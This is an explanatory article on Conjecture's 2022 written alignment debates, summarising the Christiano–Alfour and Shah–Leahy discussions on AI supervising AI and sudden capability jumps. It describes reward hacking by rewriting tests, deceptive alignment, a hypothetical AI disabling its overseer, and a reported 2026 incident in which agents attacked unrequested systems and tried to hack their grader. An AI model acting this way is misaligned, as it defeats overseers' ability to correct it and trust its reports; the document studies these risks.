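# Conjecture's 2022 AI discussions and Andrea Miotti's retrospective on them

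## What Conjecture set out to do and how the discussions were run

*Retrospective on the 2022 Conjecture AI Discussions* is a short post by Andrea Miotti about written debates that the London AI company Conjecture organised at the end of 2022. Conjecture invited researchers from leading AI laboratories, and from organisations that study or fund AI safety, to debate its staff on the difficulty of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The debates were to be published where possible. Miotti reports that four discussions took place, that some employers hindered researchers from taking part or publishing, and that Conjecture was pausing the project.

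Miotti's post appeared on LessWrong (2023), an internet forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, at 22:41 UTC on 24 February 2023. The first transcript followed at 23:03. The copy in Conjecture's *Latest Articles* is misdated 24 February 2024, a year late. The post covers the project's purpose and how it was run, and contains little about what anyone argued. According to The Org's staff profile, *Andrea Miotti*, Miotti came from technology policy consulting and had been Conjecture's head of strategy and governance since June 2022.

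### Conjecture in late 2022

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour had started Conjecture with five early employees in March 2022, less than a year before the discussions. Most of the founders and first staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that trained and released language models. Conjecture (2022), the founding announcement, described a for-profit company that would sell products and do alignment research, funded by investors such as Nat Friedman, Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried. The founders leaned towards expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, to arrive early, and they thought the first AGI would probably use the machine-learning methods of the day. If so, the opinions of people at the few laboratories already building such systems would matter a great deal.

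The same announcement committed the company to "non-disclosure-by-default" for its research, with an internal review of everything it shared. Conjecture was worried about infohazards, information that does harm by spreading, for instance by helping others build AGI sooner. The company was therefore guarded about its own work shortly before it asked other laboratories for openness, although sharing an opinion on how hard alignment is carries less of that risk than sharing a research result.

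In a review of its first eight months, dated 23 November, Conjecture (2022) judged that most of its efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem" and resolved to publish faster and with less polish. It had at first dismissed coordination between organisations as intractable, but changed its mind because other alignment laboratories had proved more willing to cooperate than it expected, and because researchers seemed to argue in good faith and change their views. It suggested that public debates on points of disagreement might even shift what researchers chose to work on. Eighteen days after the review, Alfour and Paul Christiano held their discussion.

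### The 2021 conversations that served as a model

Miotti presents the project as a successor to the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian non-profit whose researchers have long argued that AI alignment is extremely hard. From September to November 2021, they debated the subject in online chatrooms with people from other groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI took the pessimistic side in most of the exchanges. Other participants included Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Carl Shulman and Rohin Shah. MIRI published the logs "deliberately highly unedited and raw".

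One topic was how quickly AI would become transformative. Christiano argued for a "soft takeoff". He thought GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was already essentially the right kind of technology, and that steady scaling would increase its impact gradually and predictably over the coming decades. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, that it would probably arrive by surprise, and that it would then very quickly become powerful enough to save or destroy the world.

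In the logs, participants called a disagreement a crux if changing their mind about it would change their conclusion. For example, in the opening conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo proposed using AI to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky answered that such an AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, which he considered more dangerous than almost anything else one could ask of it. Ngo called this a crux on his side. Part of his optimism rested on AI doing most of the alignment work, and he would lose that reason for optimism if Yudkowsky was right about the danger.

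After his dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky noted that he had arrived with points to make and Ngo with questions, which made Yudkowsky look evasive in the transcript. He thought the discussion would have gone better if both had stated their positions first. He also asked readers not to summarise the dialogue by picking out his "main" idea, since what he stressed depended on where the other person was stuck. In a later chat, *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the two were still deciding how to begin when Yudkowsky admitted that he and his colleagues had been "very much winging it". Conjecture's discussions were more orderly, with topics agreed beforehand, a time limit and, when one was available, a moderator. Conjecture also put a long summary above each transcript, which saves readers time but risks mistaking what a speaker stressed for his main idea, as Yudkowsky had warned.

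### The case for debating in public

Miotti argues that people and organisations will have to act together to deal with AI's growing effects, and that they cannot do so without at least common knowledge of one another's positions. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the positions and knows that everyone else knows them. For example, two laboratories might each be willing to slow down if the other did, but both continue because neither is sure of the other's view. Miotti calls the discussions a "minimum-viable coordination step".

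If that is right, an outsider who reads a transcript should be able to state each speaker's position in terms the speaker would accept, and some of it should be new to the other side. *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes* begins with Christiano saying that he has only a vague sense of Alfour's pessimism and knows almost nothing about the reasons for it. Miotti claims only that common knowledge is necessary, and two laboratories that understand each other perfectly may still want different things.

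On honesty, Miotti argues that a belief stated in public works as a small commitment or prediction, whereas in private people "weasel around and take inconsistent positions over time", sometimes without noticing. If so, the transcripts should contain statements definite enough to turn out wrong, such as probabilities, dates or descriptions of events, and readers should be able to confront the speakers with them years later. But speakers who expect to be held to their words may choose vaguer ones, and because participants could edit the text before release, they were committed only to what they left in. A transcript made up mostly of hedges would count against Miotti's claim.

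Miotti also expects commenters to speed up a debate by pointing out mistakes. This is easy to check in the comments below the transcripts, which should include corrections and replies from the speakers answering them or conceding. But regular LessWrong readers know these arguments well and share many of the speakers' assumptions, so they are probably better at catching reasoning errors than at questioning premises that everyone in the conversation accepts.

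The final claim is that public debates "compound", because each group can refine what earlier groups published. If so, later writers should cite the transcripts and start from where they stopped. Conjecture's own speakers should also have got further than Yudkowsky and his opponents did, since they had the 2021 logs to build on. This claim takes the longest to test and is the hardest to attribute to any one project, because new evidence from AI systems also improves arguments about AI.

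All these benefits come from publication. A private discussion may teach its participants something, but by Miotti's reasoning it does almost nothing for the field. The number of transcripts published is therefore a measure of how far the project succeeded.

### Invitations and topics

Conjecture began by circulating a document about the project and inviting people from seven organisations, along with some independent researchers. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were AI laboratories. Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund gave grants. The Future Fund's money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and MIRI researched alignment. Conjecture gave priority to people at the AGI laboratories because they were the ones working to build AGI.

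Each discussion was between someone from Conjecture and someone from outside, so the format could bring out how each guest differed from Conjecture. Miotti describes no session that put, say, OpenAI and DeepMind in the same channel, although common knowledge would seem to matter most for coordination between laboratories.

The default topic, "How hard is Alignment?", had the same slant. Conjecture chose it because its staff disagreed with most people about the answer, and because the reasons for that disagreement bore on many other disputes. Participants settled the agenda in a short exchange beforehand and could choose a different topic. Before their session, Christiano sent Alfour six topics and Alfour sent back five, noting where the lists overlapped.

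Three terms come up constantly in answers to that question:

- Reward hacking is scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. A system that earns reward when a program passes its tests might rewrite the tests and leave the program broken.
- Deceptive alignment is behaving well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. It is harder to detect than reward hacking, since good behaviour in training is just what a deceptively aligned system would produce.
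- Interpretability covers methods for reading what a neural network computes from its internals. If such methods worked well enough, developers could look for a hidden goal directly and would not have to infer it from behaviour.

People disagree about how hard alignment is in large part because they disagree about how likely the two failures are and whether interpretability or some other check would reveal them in time.

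### Two hours of typing

In each session, participants typed messages to each other live for about 120 minutes in a separate private Slack channel. The Nonlinear Library podcast's audio version of *Shah (DeepMind) and Leahy (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes* (Jimenez, 2023) is a text-to-speech reading of the published text, not a recording of the discussion.

Because the discussions were typed, Alfour could copy one of Christiano's earlier messages and answer that line alone, and either of them could set a question aside for its own thread. People could also type at the same time, so replies sometimes arrived in the middle of an explanation. Shah offered to hold back his quick reactions until Leahy had finished defining a term. Typing was also slow. LessWrong lists the Christiano transcript as a 47-minute read, including a summary that repeats much of it, so a session produced well under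 an hour of reading material.

Conjecture used a moderator when it could find one. The moderator's job was to help the participants identify and address their cruxes, keep the conversation moving and summarise the points of disagreement. Conjecture had talked to MIRI about supplying moderators, but Miotti says in a comment under the post that this did not work out.

Akash Wasil did this job in the conversation between Shah and Leahy. He opened by asking how "hard" each of them thought alignment would be and what they meant by "hard", and offered a second prompt about a term Leahy uses for sudden jumps in capability. While Leahy was typing, Wasil wrote out a guess at Shah's position and asked which parts were wrong. Shah replied that he could not tell without a definition of "gradual", which the two sides had not yet agreed on.

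After the discussions, Conjecture planned to clean up the transcripts, add summaries and publish them on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Participants could edit, redact or veto the text before publication.

### The four discussions

Paul Christiano worked at ARC. Filan (2021), introducing him on a podcast, said he had gone to OpenAI after a doctorate in learning theory and eventually ran its language model alignment team. He had also been one of Yudkowsky's main opponents in the MIRI series. Alfour spoke for Conjecture.

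John Wentworth, an independent researcher, wrote much of the work on "natural abstractions", the hypothesis that very different minds would arrive at many of the same concepts for describing the world.

Miotti refers to another participant only as a person working at DeepMind. Rohin Shah, who debated Leahy, identified himself in the comments as that participant. TalkRL, a podcast on reinforcement learning, describes him as a research scientist at DeepMind and the editor of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022) shows that he too had debated Yudkowsky, so at least two of Conjecture's four guests had already taken part in this kind of exchange.

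The fourth guest was an OpenAI researcher whom Miotti does not name. The index page for the series, *2022 Conjecture AI Discussions* (Miotti, 2023), lists transcripts only for Christiano and Shah.

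## Paul Christiano and Gabriel Alfour on supervising AI with AI

Christiano and Alfour spent most of their 11 December 2022 discussion on whether AI systems could help people supervise other AI systems. They came to the question through Alfour's pessimism. He said that companies were in a "race to the bottom" towards AGI, that alignment was hard in ways that people are bad at dealing with, and that the race left little time to get better.

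Christiano asked whether the race meant in practice that companies would spend too little on alignment or that they would refuse to slow down. Alfour's main worry was that spending would not produce useful work, because funders can hardly tell good alignment research from bad. Christiano did not see what that had to do with a race, since a company could spend 30% of its resources on alignment and still get nothing for it. The argument therefore depended mostly on the claim that alignment is unusually hard.

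### Whether alignment research gets feedback

Alfour thought alignment research lacked feedback. In his view, "intelligence", "alignment" and "corrigibility" (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it) are too big to study whole. He thought people are bad at breaking such concepts into smaller parts without plenty of measurements to guide them, and bad at agreeing about abstractions. He gave psychology, sociology and philosophy as examples.

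Christiano disagreed. He thought researchers could "almost certainly" study reward hacking in the lab in advance and test remedies in a way that should carry over to the extreme case, where AI systems seize power to secure their reward. He put the chance of being able to study deceptive alignment in the same way above 50%, if it is a problem at all. He was less sure because a deceptive model might not appear in the lab and would hide its aims outside it. He added that most proposed methods come with tests of their own. For example, if a method relies on understanding a model's internals, researchers can check whether they understand the internals of models that are still harmless.

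Alfour doubted that good behaviour in the lab would reveal much about behaviour in the world. He wrote that he would be "very surprised" if a generalist agent could learn new things and act in the real world without someone having already pushed it into runaway self-improvement that killed everyone. This prediction is the most open to refutation in the transcript, and it has held up poorly. By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, in an essay calling for stronger safeguards, described models that operate computers, collaborate with people and one another, and carry out research projects (Pachocki, 2026, *An Alien Mind*). Alfour could reply that these models do not yet learn new things in the sense he meant. Even so, researchers have had capable agents to study before any catastrophe, and he expected them to lack that kind of feedback.

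Part of Alfour's doubt came from what he called phase shifts, when a system starts to represent knowledge or values in a qualitatively different way. A system might store information in one part of its environment during training and in another once people are using it, without anyone noticing. Christiano answered that models change how they represent things all the time. He argued that researchers can study such shifts if they are common, and that if there is only one, Alfour should be able to say when it comes and why. They also briefly discussed whether interpretability methods would still work on models trained against them. Christiano and then Miotti asked whether Alfour's doubts extended to reward hacking, but Alfour never answered.

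### How the planner and the supervisor work

Christiano offered supervision by AI assistants as an example of work that he would count as progress and Alfour might not. After many questions from Alfour, the scheme came to this:

1. A planning model proposes an action.
2. A person asks a supervising model what the action would lead to. In Christiano's example, the question is what turning on a machine will do to the temperature of a room, and the supervisor answers that there is a 30% chance it falls and a 70% chance it stays the same.
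3. With the supervisor's help, the person scores the action. The score is the planner's reward.
4. The person also scores the supervisor's answer for accuracy, questioning the supervisor further and comparing the answer with alternatives.
5. If the action goes ahead, both models see the result.

The planner and the supervisor are two outputs of the same neural network. Training shapes the network's internals for both jobs, so the supervisor can use whatever the planner learns about the world. Christiano usually imagined that the person scores an action before seeing its result. For instance, the planner might propose using a calculator, and the supervisor could rate that as risky before it happened.

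If all this works, any action that the planner knows people would dislike on reflection earns a low reward, and training favours a planner that tries to act well. Christiano saw two main ways it could fail. The evaluations might not be good enough, or the planner might be deceptively aligned. The supervisor is meant to fix the evaluations but does not directly address deception.

Christiano wanted the supervisor's answers to be at least as correct as the planner's own implicit beliefs, though he did not expect it to foresee everything. He argued that training can always settle on reporting those beliefs, and will settle on different answers only if they score better. But people do the scoring, and a false answer that convinces them might score better than a true one. Christiano was well aware of this problem, and said his own work focused on cases where the planner understands something but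 the supervisor does not use that understanding in its answers.

### A planner that sees years ahead

Alfour then asked Christiano to find the mistake in a thought experiment. Suppose people and their supervisor can judge plans up to one day into the future. The planner learns to avoid plans that turn out badly within a day, or even within a week. Then it gains the ability to plan years ahead. It recommends a plan that does harm far in the future, the supervisor and the people approve it, and they "get screwed".

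Christiano replied, "I don't think it's even wrong?" He said the example assumed that the planner improved and the supervisor did not, and he asked how the planner would learn to plan a year ahead without having carried out year-long plans. It might reason deductively, or it might have a planning routine that works for a few steps and generalises to many. Christiano said he could list dozens of such mechanisms, and that whichever one Alfour chose, he would try to show that it helped the supervisor too.

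Alfour suggested training a model on harder and harder real-life tasks until it had learned enough heuristics to invent new ones quickly. This sounded to Christiano like "and then a miracle occurs". Alfour then gave the example of a model that looks up teaching techniques on the internet and tries ten of them, of which only the last works. But the supervisor learns from the same experiments, so it would know about the tenth technique too.

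Christiano had the stronger argument about ability, because Alfour never named a capability that only the planner would gain. But the example can be fixed by supposing that both models can predict what a plan will do in its third year. If people have only ever checked the supervisor's answers about the next day, its training doesn't guarantee that it will be as truthful about the third year. The danger is then that the supervisor can predict the plan's effects but doesn't report them, which is the problem Christiano was already working on.

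### The larger system

Once he understood the scheme, Alfour objected instead that the system that predicts, acts and learns might gradually grow beyond the planner, as the planner came to rely on tools, stored notes and other parts of its environment. The supervisor could then report the planner's beliefs perfectly and still miss what the larger system was doing, and the planner might not notice either.

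Christiano took the simplest version, in which the planner writes a successor that takes over its job. He hoped the planner would align its successor just as people had tried to align the planner. If the successor was the main source of difficulty, he thought Alfour was putting off the explanation. Alfour was saying that the planner is hard to align because it will build a successor that it cannot align. That doesn't explain why the successor is hard to align, and if the reason is that it will build a successor of its own, the difficulty is still unexplained.

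Alfour answered that people see less and less of the relevant computation as the system grows, so their evaluations stop capturing its effects. He also doubted that the planner would care as much as people do about preserving values over the long term. Christiano pointed out that people would be training it on the work they care about, so if AI systems spend 10% of their time on alignment, alignment is 10% of what training optimises them to do. Alfour replied that the order matters and that he did not know how to get AI to do the alignment work before the AI became dangerous.

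Christiano asked how this differed from people using tools, which also moves some of the thinking out of human heads. Alfour said it didn't. He argued that evolution had selected humans for reproductive success, and that language, writing, markets and states had each moved them further from it. Christiano objected that people never cared about reproductive success as such, so learning to talk was hardly an alignment failure. He said something like culture might well develop among AI systems and change what they pursue. But someone who worried about writing's effect on human values before it existed should have concluded that people would have a long time to deal with it. With AI, he said, "both sides of the ledger are faster", so Alfour would have to show that AI systems change in ways they are trying to avoid, and that they do so faster than they get better at preventing such changes.

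Alfour agreed that this was what he had to show, and called it a crux he wanted to explore. About 30 minutes were left.

Christiano used some of that time to list the unresolved points. He had already accepted that interpretability, training on human feedback and adversarial training (training on inputs designed to make a model misbehave) would not help with the risk Alfour was describing. He had also accepted that a model working with something as simple as pencil and paper could in principle disempower everyone without representing that aim internally.

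Other disagreements had narrowed. The one over the example of the far-sighted planner was now about finding a mechanism. On the size of the system, Christiano was sceptical about one large network running serially, but more willing to agree about one network run trillions of times in parallel.

Christiano and Alfour did not resolve the crux, the timing of phase shifts, or the question about reward hacking. Neither was sure how close Alfour's worry was to the "sharp left turn", a rapid rise in capabilities during which good behaviour fails to carry over. They left most of the other open questions alone because those depended on the crux, and spent the last 20 minutes discussing what companies would do.

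### Forecasts of spending

Christiano expected alignment to receive between 5% and 50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked. Alfour expected 1–5%, and warned that after a small accident, alignment spending is hard to tell apart from public relations. Christiano suspected that they disagreed mostly about what counts as alignment, and that Alfour would say most of the same budget was not real alignment.

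The nearest figure from 2026, though not really comparable, is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its computing for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Taken at face value, 6% is just inside Christiano's range and just outside Alfour's. But the estimate covers one week at one company and counts computing, not money, and "safety" may include work that neither man would call alignment. Anthropic also writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it expects its numbers to shift if AI developers coordinate on slowing down.

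Other numbers measure less directly what the two men were guessing at. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the company's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs, but this is computing used in day-to-day operation. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* classifies the laboratories' research by title, so it measures output rather than spending. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic has moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and related projects. That suggests spending does rise when the risks look worse, as Christiano expected, though the number means little without the size of the whole staff.

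### What it would take to persuade the companies

Christiano thought companies were not slowing down in 2022 because existing systems posed very little risk, which was true and therefore hard to argue with. He expected two kinds of evidence to change their minds. Exercises in which testers try to get a system to do harm might show that a takeover was possible but unlikely. Lab experiments might show an AI that behaves well while an overseer can correct it, then disables the overseer as soon as it can, with no failed attempts beforehand. He thought this combined evidence of ability and motive would be enough to persuade DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

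Alfour expected people to dismiss the experiments because they took place in a lab. He also did not expect useful warnings from the real world, where an AI would not try anything until it was likely to succeed. Christiano worried that a model trained with human evaluators might misbehave only once it surpassed humans. In that case, a test with an artificially weak overseer would not reveal the problem.

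In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), are consistent with Christiano's view of the earlier years. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception.

Amodei changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of an incident involving a swarm of OpenAI agents. Neither was a lab demonstration. In the incident, the agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. Amodei thought a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could have done catastrophic damage.

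The incident counts against Alfour's view that AI would give no warning, since the agents misbehaved openly while still too weak to do great harm. It fits Christiano's expectation of high-profile failures short of a takeover attempt, though it is unclear whether his lab experiments would have been enough without it. The incident also gives some support to Alfour's worry about larger systems, because the agents acted as a group and sacrificed themselves for its success. But the part of that worry that would defeat interpretability is that the individual agents would have no representation of what the group was doing, and nothing in Amodei's account suggests that this was the case.

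### Delay, and Amodei's proposal

If the risks looked significant but subtle, Christiano expected concern to delay AI development by three to six months. In the median case where things go badly, he expected a delay of one to two years, and thought anything longer would be hard for institutional and political reasons. Alfour agreed with these numbers, which the published summary does not mention. He thought much of the delay would come from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, because they were concerned about the risks and were in the lead.

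Constantin reports that OpenAI paused some frontier training in August 2026, while Anthropic saw no need to. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the initial training of its next model from November to January, by six weeks or more, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

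Anthropic's six-week delay is about half the shortest delay that Christiano forecast, and it applies to one company. The comparison is rough, because he set no date and was forecasting the combined effect of everyone's concern. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if safety has not improved enough by January. It also gives Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If that is right, a delay of one to two years would erase that lead unless China slowed down too.

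The announcement came in Amodei's (2026) essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" and proposes five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human guidance. The last principle, pacing, would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

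Such thresholds need a measure that rival companies accept. Pachocki has suggested "common limits" based partly on how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Companies would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their systems. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing its own figures and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan also warned that text prediction has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not reflect later training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

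Amodei's essay also answers Alfour's point about a race to the bottom. Amodei grants that commercial competition drives one, but argues that a careful company can start a "race to the top" by making safety something rivals have to match. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed law but thinks Anthropic is running both races at once, pushing others towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

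Anthropic's voluntary speed limit is a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on improving later models. The law that Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) points out in *AI*, citing Reuters.

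## Rohin Shah and Connor Leahy on sudden jumps in AI capability

Christiano and Alfour never worked out whether Alfour's worry was the same as the sharp left turn (SLT). Shah and Leahy started with the SLT in their discussion, which Akash Wasil moderated in December 2022 and Jimenez posted on LessWrong on 1 May 2023. Shah said he could list ways to make alignment easier, but he expected Leahy to answer "but SLT" and would then have to ask what that meant, so he asked Leahy to define the term first.

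### What Leahy meant by a sharp left turn

Leahy disliked the name because it suggests an AI that deceives people and then turns on them, and his worry doesn't require deception. He expected a few general skills, which he loosely called "optimization" or "consequentialism", to help with almost any task. Training on a wider range of tasks favours these skills, so a strong system will cope well with new tasks, much as an AI that can drive many kinds of red car can probably drive a blue one.

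Leahy saw no similar reason for good goals to carry over. A system that has learned a slightly wrong version of helping people may look fine while it is weak, then become able to do something like hooking everyone up to "super heroin". He thought this could happen fast, and that people understood intelligence too poorly to predict it.

Shah agreed with almost all of this, though not that the goals would definitely be wrong. But he had expected a claim about how sharp the change would be. When Leahy began to argue that it would be fast, Shah suggested that he first say exactly what the change was, including whether the AI would start or end at roughly human level and whether humans had gone through a sharp left turn themselves.

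Leahy answered that he expected several "intelligence gated" abilities rather than one discrete event. Each of these abilities lets a system improve itself once it is intelligent enough to use it. For example, humans can reflect on their own thinking and improve it, but chimpanzees can't. He also thought AI systems were already strong in some respects, such as memory, and held back by others, so removing one bottleneck would let them advance quickly to the next. He said humans had gone through a sharp left turn over the last 10,000 years, and arguably another over the last 150.

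He did not say what level an AI would start from or reach. Shah was "still broadly on board", since he too expected more intelligent systems to get better at making themselves more intelligent, in a runaway feedback loop. Shah still had nothing to reject in the definition, because it did not specify how much a system would improve or how quickly.

### The argument from human history

Leahy gave two reasons to expect sharp jumps. One was that they would be catastrophic and nobody could rule them out, so people should worry until they had a theory that could. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make a jump likely.

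His other reason was human history. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, have gone to the moon, and they got from farming to space travel in a very short time. Leahy credited larger brains, then language and culture, then better ways of thinking, such as the scientific method. He thought all three favoured AI, which has no skull to limit its size, and that mostly biology had kept humans from advancing even faster.

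Two commenters pointed out that human brains did not grow over the last 10,000 years, so brain size can't explain the jumps that Leahy dated to that period. One offered a charitable reading, in which brain size only illustrates how valuable a little extra intelligence is, but noted that it would then have no bearing on how sharp the jumps were. The same commenter noticed that the summary gave "1000" years instead of 10,000. The summary now has the right number, but it still lists brain size as the first cause.

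Miotti hoped for this kind of help from readers. The mistake matters because, without brain growth, culture and science have to explain human progress over the last 10,000 years. Both built up over many generations, and language models already learn much of what culture and science produced from their training text. An AI might still develop a much faster culture of its own, as Christiano had allowed, but the human record is weaker evidence that a small increase in a network's size will cause a sudden jump in capability.

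### Whether people can keep up

Shah turned to the point at which people can no longer keep up with AI systems that are improving themselves. He thought the important question was whether a model at that point would be aligned enough to keep itself aligned as it became more intelligent. Leahy agreed that such a model would solve the problem, but he didn't see how anyone would build one, or even check whether they had.

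He also asked what "keep up" meant. By Shah's definition, people are keeping up if they can verify for themselves whether an individual AI decision was good or bad, even if this takes a lot of effort. They need high confidence but not certainty. They have stopped keeping up when they can't tell whether the AI's decisions are good or just look good, and have to trust it.

With that settled, Shah argued as follows:

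1. Suppose people can keep up until AI systems are about as coherent as humans, meaning roughly that they pursue goals as consistently as humans do.
2. By supervising the systems closely, people then have a real chance of giving them roughly the right motivations.
3. People should be about as optimistic about such an AI becoming vastly more intelligent as they would be about a human doing so.
4. Shah was reasonably optimistic about an intelligent, careful human. It follows that nobody should be confident of doom, in which AI escapes control and disempowers humanity.

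He was not predicting that this would happen, only giving it enough probability to make confidence in doom a mistake.

Leahy doubted nearly every part of it. He thought that a system as coherent as a human, built with as much computing power and data as the then-unreleased GPT-4, might already be AGI, and then it would be too late. He doubted that watching a system's outputs reveals much about its motivations. He thought people could not fully control even GPT-3, which often did things its users didn't want and produced far more text than anyone could check. He was also unsure about the human, since nobody has ever seen a person suddenly get 1,000 times more memory or speed.

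The doubt about timing has held up worst, because the capable agents that are evidence against Alfour's prediction are also evidence against this doubt. Leahy could reply that these agents are still less coherent than people. But if so, researchers have had years to practise supervising powerful systems before the point he feared, which is what Shah's argument depends on.

To handle the volume of text, Shah suggested having other AI systems estimate which outputs need a person's attention. Leahy said this only moved the problem to the supervising system, which would have to be both powerful and trustworthy in situations nobody had tested. Shah also thought a sensible human would refuse to have 1,000 times more neurons attached, because the result was unpredictable. Leahy replied, "But this is how we currently build ML systems!" He had a point, because an AI's caution about its own upgrades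 helps only if the AI decides on them, and in 2022 companies made those decisions.

### Ninety per cent against "less likely than not"

Wasil asked how likely doom was. Leahy put it at 90%, adding that he would have said 99% if he were more overconfident. Shah said "less likely than not". Wasil was struck that their estimates differed so much when they had agreed on most of the points so far. Shah thought this was common. He didn't feel he disagreed much with Yudkowsky or Nate Soares, both of MIRI, either, except about "the nature of intelligence".

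Part of the explanation is that they had mostly agreed about what could happen. Someone can accept that goals can fail to carry over and that AI can speed up its own improvement, and still put the chance of disaster at either 10% or 90%. Leahy tended to treat a danger that nobody could rule out as the default, while Shah asked whether the good outcomes were improbable enough to justify such confidence. Leahy granted that alignment might turn out to be easy, and that nothing known at the time ruled this out. That is hard to reconcile with 90%, unless he had further reasons to think that poorly understood systems usually go wrong. Shah's argument counts against being confident of doom, but it doesn't show that the probability is below one half.

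### How sudden is too sudden

Shah and Leahy found a sharper disagreement once Shah asked for a concrete story. He proposed one in which an AI with goals deliberately builds a more intelligent AI to pursue them. Leahy asked instead about an accident in which a model, GPT-N, gets slightly better at reasoning coherently, and the result, "GPT-N+0.1", suddenly has very different aims that nobody intended.

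Shah found this implausible if the new model also takes over the world, and called it a sharp left turn that was "too sharp". He expected companies to first deploy a somewhat more coherent model, which might then build the dangerous one. He thought at least a year would pass between systems that pursue things as coherently as humans do and a system that takes over, and he expected the gap to be longer than that.

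Leahy replied that he was trying to be less certain than Shah, and that a much shorter gap would surprise him only a little. In the published summary, however, he "expects less than a year is needed". Miotti wanted public debates to commit people to definite predictions, but this summary attributes to Leahy a prediction he didn't make.

Leahy then asked what people could do in a single year to make things go well. Shah answered that much of the work would come earlier, since coherence must have been hard to achieve in this scenario. By then, companies would have AI tools for oversight and teams trained to use them. They would notice coherence emerging, put extra effort into training that model, and penalise it whenever it did something they didn't want. The model might still learn to deceive them, but in Shah's story it didn't, because the intended motivation was simpler to learn.

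Leahy thought this amounted to "in worlds where we develop the tools to solve alignment, we solve alignment". Shah expected those tools because "people are trying to do it". Leahy replied that at most 200 people were trying, and that they were still struggling with easier versions of the problem. Wasil quoted an old prediction of Shah's that AI systems would become easier to interpret as they adopted human concepts. Shah still expected this when comparing future systems with those of around 2018, but much less so when comparing them with those of 2022, whose concepts were already fairly crisp and would probably now grow more complex.

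In a side thread, Shah dated the singularity, when self-improvement runs away, to "roughly 2050". Before then, he expected AI tools to take over data entry, most customer support and most website coding. His date now looks late, given AI's growing role in its own development, which is one of Amodei's reasons for seeking a slowdown. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined that role in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), with access to extensive non-public data from Anthropic. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

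Crossing such a threshold is far from a singularity, but it suggests that the feedback loop both men expected may be starting more than twenty years before Shah's date. That would leave less time for the preparation in his scenario, although he was also counting on an early warning like this one.

### Lilac and violet

With about ten minutes left, Shah still did not see why Leahy thought people couldn't supervise the models of 2022. Leahy answered that failures in language models are very hard to debug. He said he might notice that a model keeps confusing lilac and violet and still be unable to fix it.

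Shah had claimed only that people can notice when a model does bad things. He guessed that the colour mix-up came from a missing capability, which is hard to add. Motivation seemed easier to change, since a little further training (fine-tuning) on example summaries gets a model to write summaries. Leahy didn't see how to tell a missing capability from a lack of motivation. He said the model might know the difference between the colours but prefer to say "lilac". A model that summarises well on the training examples might also still fail bizarrely on 17th-century Bulgarian literature, and nobody would know until a customer tried it.

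Shah asked whether Leahy had tried fine-tuning. Leahy replied that fine-tuning might correct the examples he looked at, but he wanted a technique that ensured the model would use "lilac" correctly even in cases he never checked. He considered such a technique necessary for alignment, though far from sufficient.

In 2022, Shah rejected this as a test of progress. A model can fail in an unusual case because it lacks knowledge, so demanding perfect behaviour everywhere confuses capability with alignment. He preferred to ask whether people can fix bad behaviour in cases where the model already knew how to behave well. This is the better measure of a model's motivation, but it applies only to failures that someone has found, and Leahy was worried about failures that no one had found.

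Shah argued separately that such corrections would eventually produce well-motivated systems. He said people would notice a model's bad behaviour and train against it, and the easiest way for training to remove that behaviour would be to make the model want to do good. Leahy found this interesting and asked for a write-up, but Shah said he had oversold the idea and there was no more to it than that. The session ended there, though Leahy called the point a crux and said he would have liked to discuss it more.

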